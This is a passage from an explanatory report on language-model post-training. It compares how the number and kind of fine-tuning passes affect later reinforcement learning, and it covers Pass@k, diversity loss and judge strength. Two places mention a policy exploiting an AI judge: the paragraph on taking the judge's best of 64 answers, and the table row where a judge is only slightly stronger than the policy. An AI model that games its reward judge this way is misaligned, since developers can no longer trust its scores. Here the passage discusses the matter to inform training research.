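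The bugs affected general tools for SFT, including TRL and Llama-Factory, and produced no error message. Any study that used those tools in the affected settings may have underestimated SFT, including studies that compare it directly with RL and don't test mixed methods.

### How much SFT is too much

The team that trains an SFT model often passes the version with the highest test score to another team for RL. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether that version is the best one to start RL from. They trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours, and measured accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks before and after GRPO with a verifiable reward.

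Test scores after SFT kept improving with more passes over the same demonstrations, but results after RL did not. For Mistral-NeMo-12B, accuracy after SFT rose for up to four passes, while accuracy after RL stopped improving at two. In another comparison, eight passes took four times as much computation as two and gave a better SFT model, but after RL that model was clearly worse than the one trained for two passes.

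The type of demonstration had a similar effect. Training on the shortest solutions raised scores fastest during SFT, probably because those solutions were closest to what the model already wrote. After RL, however, these models were often worse than those trained on solutions of varied length.

The likely cause is a loss of diversity. Suppose two SFT models each attempt the same two problems (the figures are invented). The narrow model always solves the first and never the second, so it averages 50%. The broad model solves each problem on 40% of its attempts, so it averages 40%. The narrow model scores higher, but each group of its answers is either all right or all wrong, which gives GRPO no training signal. 98% of the broad model's groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers, so RL can push its success rate on both problems towards 100%.

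Accuracy on a single attempt hides this difference, but accuracy over many attempts reveals it. With 64 attempts at each problem, the narrow model still solves only half of them, while the broad model almost certainly solves both. Kang and colleagues call this measure Pass@64 and estimate it by sampling more than 64 answers. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one correct answer is

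Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n.

The team also measured the loss on demonstrations kept out of training. As with InstructGPT, this loss eventually rose as the models trained repeatedly on the same data, even while their scores improved. The rise is another sign that the models had narrowed their range of answers.

The table shows how well each measure, taken before RL, predicted the models' ranking by accuracy after RL. A value of 1 would mean a perfect prediction of the ranking. The models in each column differed in the number of demonstrations and the number of training passes over them.

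| Measure taken after SFT | Llama3-8B | Mistral-NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one attempt | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Loss on unseen demonstrations | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy with 64 attempts | 0.95 | 0.92 |

When the team instead varied which demonstrations the models learned from, Pass@64 had an even larger advantage over single-attempt accuracy in ranking the models, with values of 0.94 and 0.98 against 0.69 and 0.70. Loss on unseen demonstrations isn't useful for that comparison, because each dataset has its own style and some styles are easier to predict than others.

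*Illusion of Alignment* (2026) reports a good final result from a model that scored poorly after SFT. The model was trained to ask questions that uncover hidden disagreements in a conversation. Its F1 score combines the share of reported disagreements that are real with the share of real disagreements that it finds. The untrained baseline scored 28.0%, RL alone barely improved on that, and SFT alone reached at most 38.1%, but SFT followed by RL reached 51.8%. That RL run started from an SFT model that scored only 26.6%. The SFT model had learned from a small, filtered dataset to ask a few good questions, and RL then taught it to find more of the disagreements.

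These results suggest stopping SFT early, but not as early as possible. Yu and colleagues cite two groups, Ding and colleagues and Xinran Li and colleagues, who found that early SFT checkpoints made better starting points for RL. But in most of Kang and colleagues' experiments, two passes over half the demonstrations beat one pass over all of them, both before and after RL. Moderate repetition seems to help the model learn the method before further repetition narrows its answers. Ren and colleagues found that long SFT improved performance on unfamiliar tasks, but this is compatible with the other results because their models had no RL stage afterwards.

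Changing the SFT loss might also preserve diversity. The survey describes one method that concentrates training on tokens the model is uncertain about, and another that raises the probability of the demonstrated token while keeping the relative probabilities of the alternatives. In the apples problem, the second method would make "4" more likely without changing how likely "four" is relative to "5".

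Kang and colleagues' experiments all used mathematics, GRPO and verifiable rewards. Loss of diversity should matter with an AI judge too, since comparing two nearly identical answers can produce little except noise. But Pass@64 has no exact equivalent without a program to identify correct answers. Taking the judge's highest score among 64 answers may select the answer that best exploits the judge.

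### When RL does better without SFT

For some models, training on demonstrations before RL reduced the final score. SFT substantially improved Qwen3-4B-Base on Kang and colleagues' mathematics tests, but repeated passes over the demonstrations left it worse after RL. In some of their experiments, RL gave a substantially better result when applied directly to a base model than when applied to an SFT model with a higher initial score. Pretraining may already have taught the base model to produce enough correct solutions for RL to reinforce.

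Studies of models that reason about images have found similar results. According to Yu and colleagues, Jierun Chen and colleagues found that several combinations, including SFT followed by RL, alternating stages and merging separately trained models, could do worse than RL alone. Another group found that SFT helped later RL mainly when the base model was weak and could harm strong base models. Hardy Chen and colleagues also found that SFT could impair later RL, and that copying a teacher's displays of sudden insight could lower performance.

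The difference between weak and strong base models may explain why Limozin and colleagues saw their largest gains with Llama, while Kang and colleagues saw harm with Qwen3. But the two teams also used different demonstrations and amounts of training, which could explain the results too. Before deciding on SFT, a developer can sample from the base model to check how strong it is. If it already produces varied, successful answers to most prompts, demonstrations have less to add and are more likely to displace answers that already work.

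### What to expect from a second stage

The effect of judge strength is the least settled. Lee and colleagues' small judge did almost as well as their large one, but they compared the two only after SFT on weak demonstrations. No experiment appears to have varied the judge's strength after SFT on a strong teacher's demonstrations. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that larger reasoning models gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, so a stronger teacher should leave fewer unsafe behaviors for RL to correct.

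| Condition before RL | Expected effect of adding RL | Evidence | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher much weaker than the judge | Large gain, if the base model can use the feedback | Sharma and colleagues; Lee and colleagues | AI judge |
| Teacher as strong as the judge | Little or no gain in following instructions | Sharma and colleagues | AI judge |
| Judge only slightly stronger than the policy | Gain at first, then decline as the policy exploits the judge | Kenton and colleagues | AI judge |
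| Successful answers almost absent | Little or no gain until SFT makes them more common | Chu and colleagues; Limozin and colleagues | Verifiable only |
| Success rate of about 60% to 80% on training problems | Gain of about 5 to 10 points | Limozin and colleagues | Verifiable only |
| A few passes over varied demonstrations | Often the best final result | Kang and colleagues | Verifiable only |
| Many passes over the same demonstrations | Smaller gain, and sometimes a lower final score | Kang and colleagues | Verifiable only |
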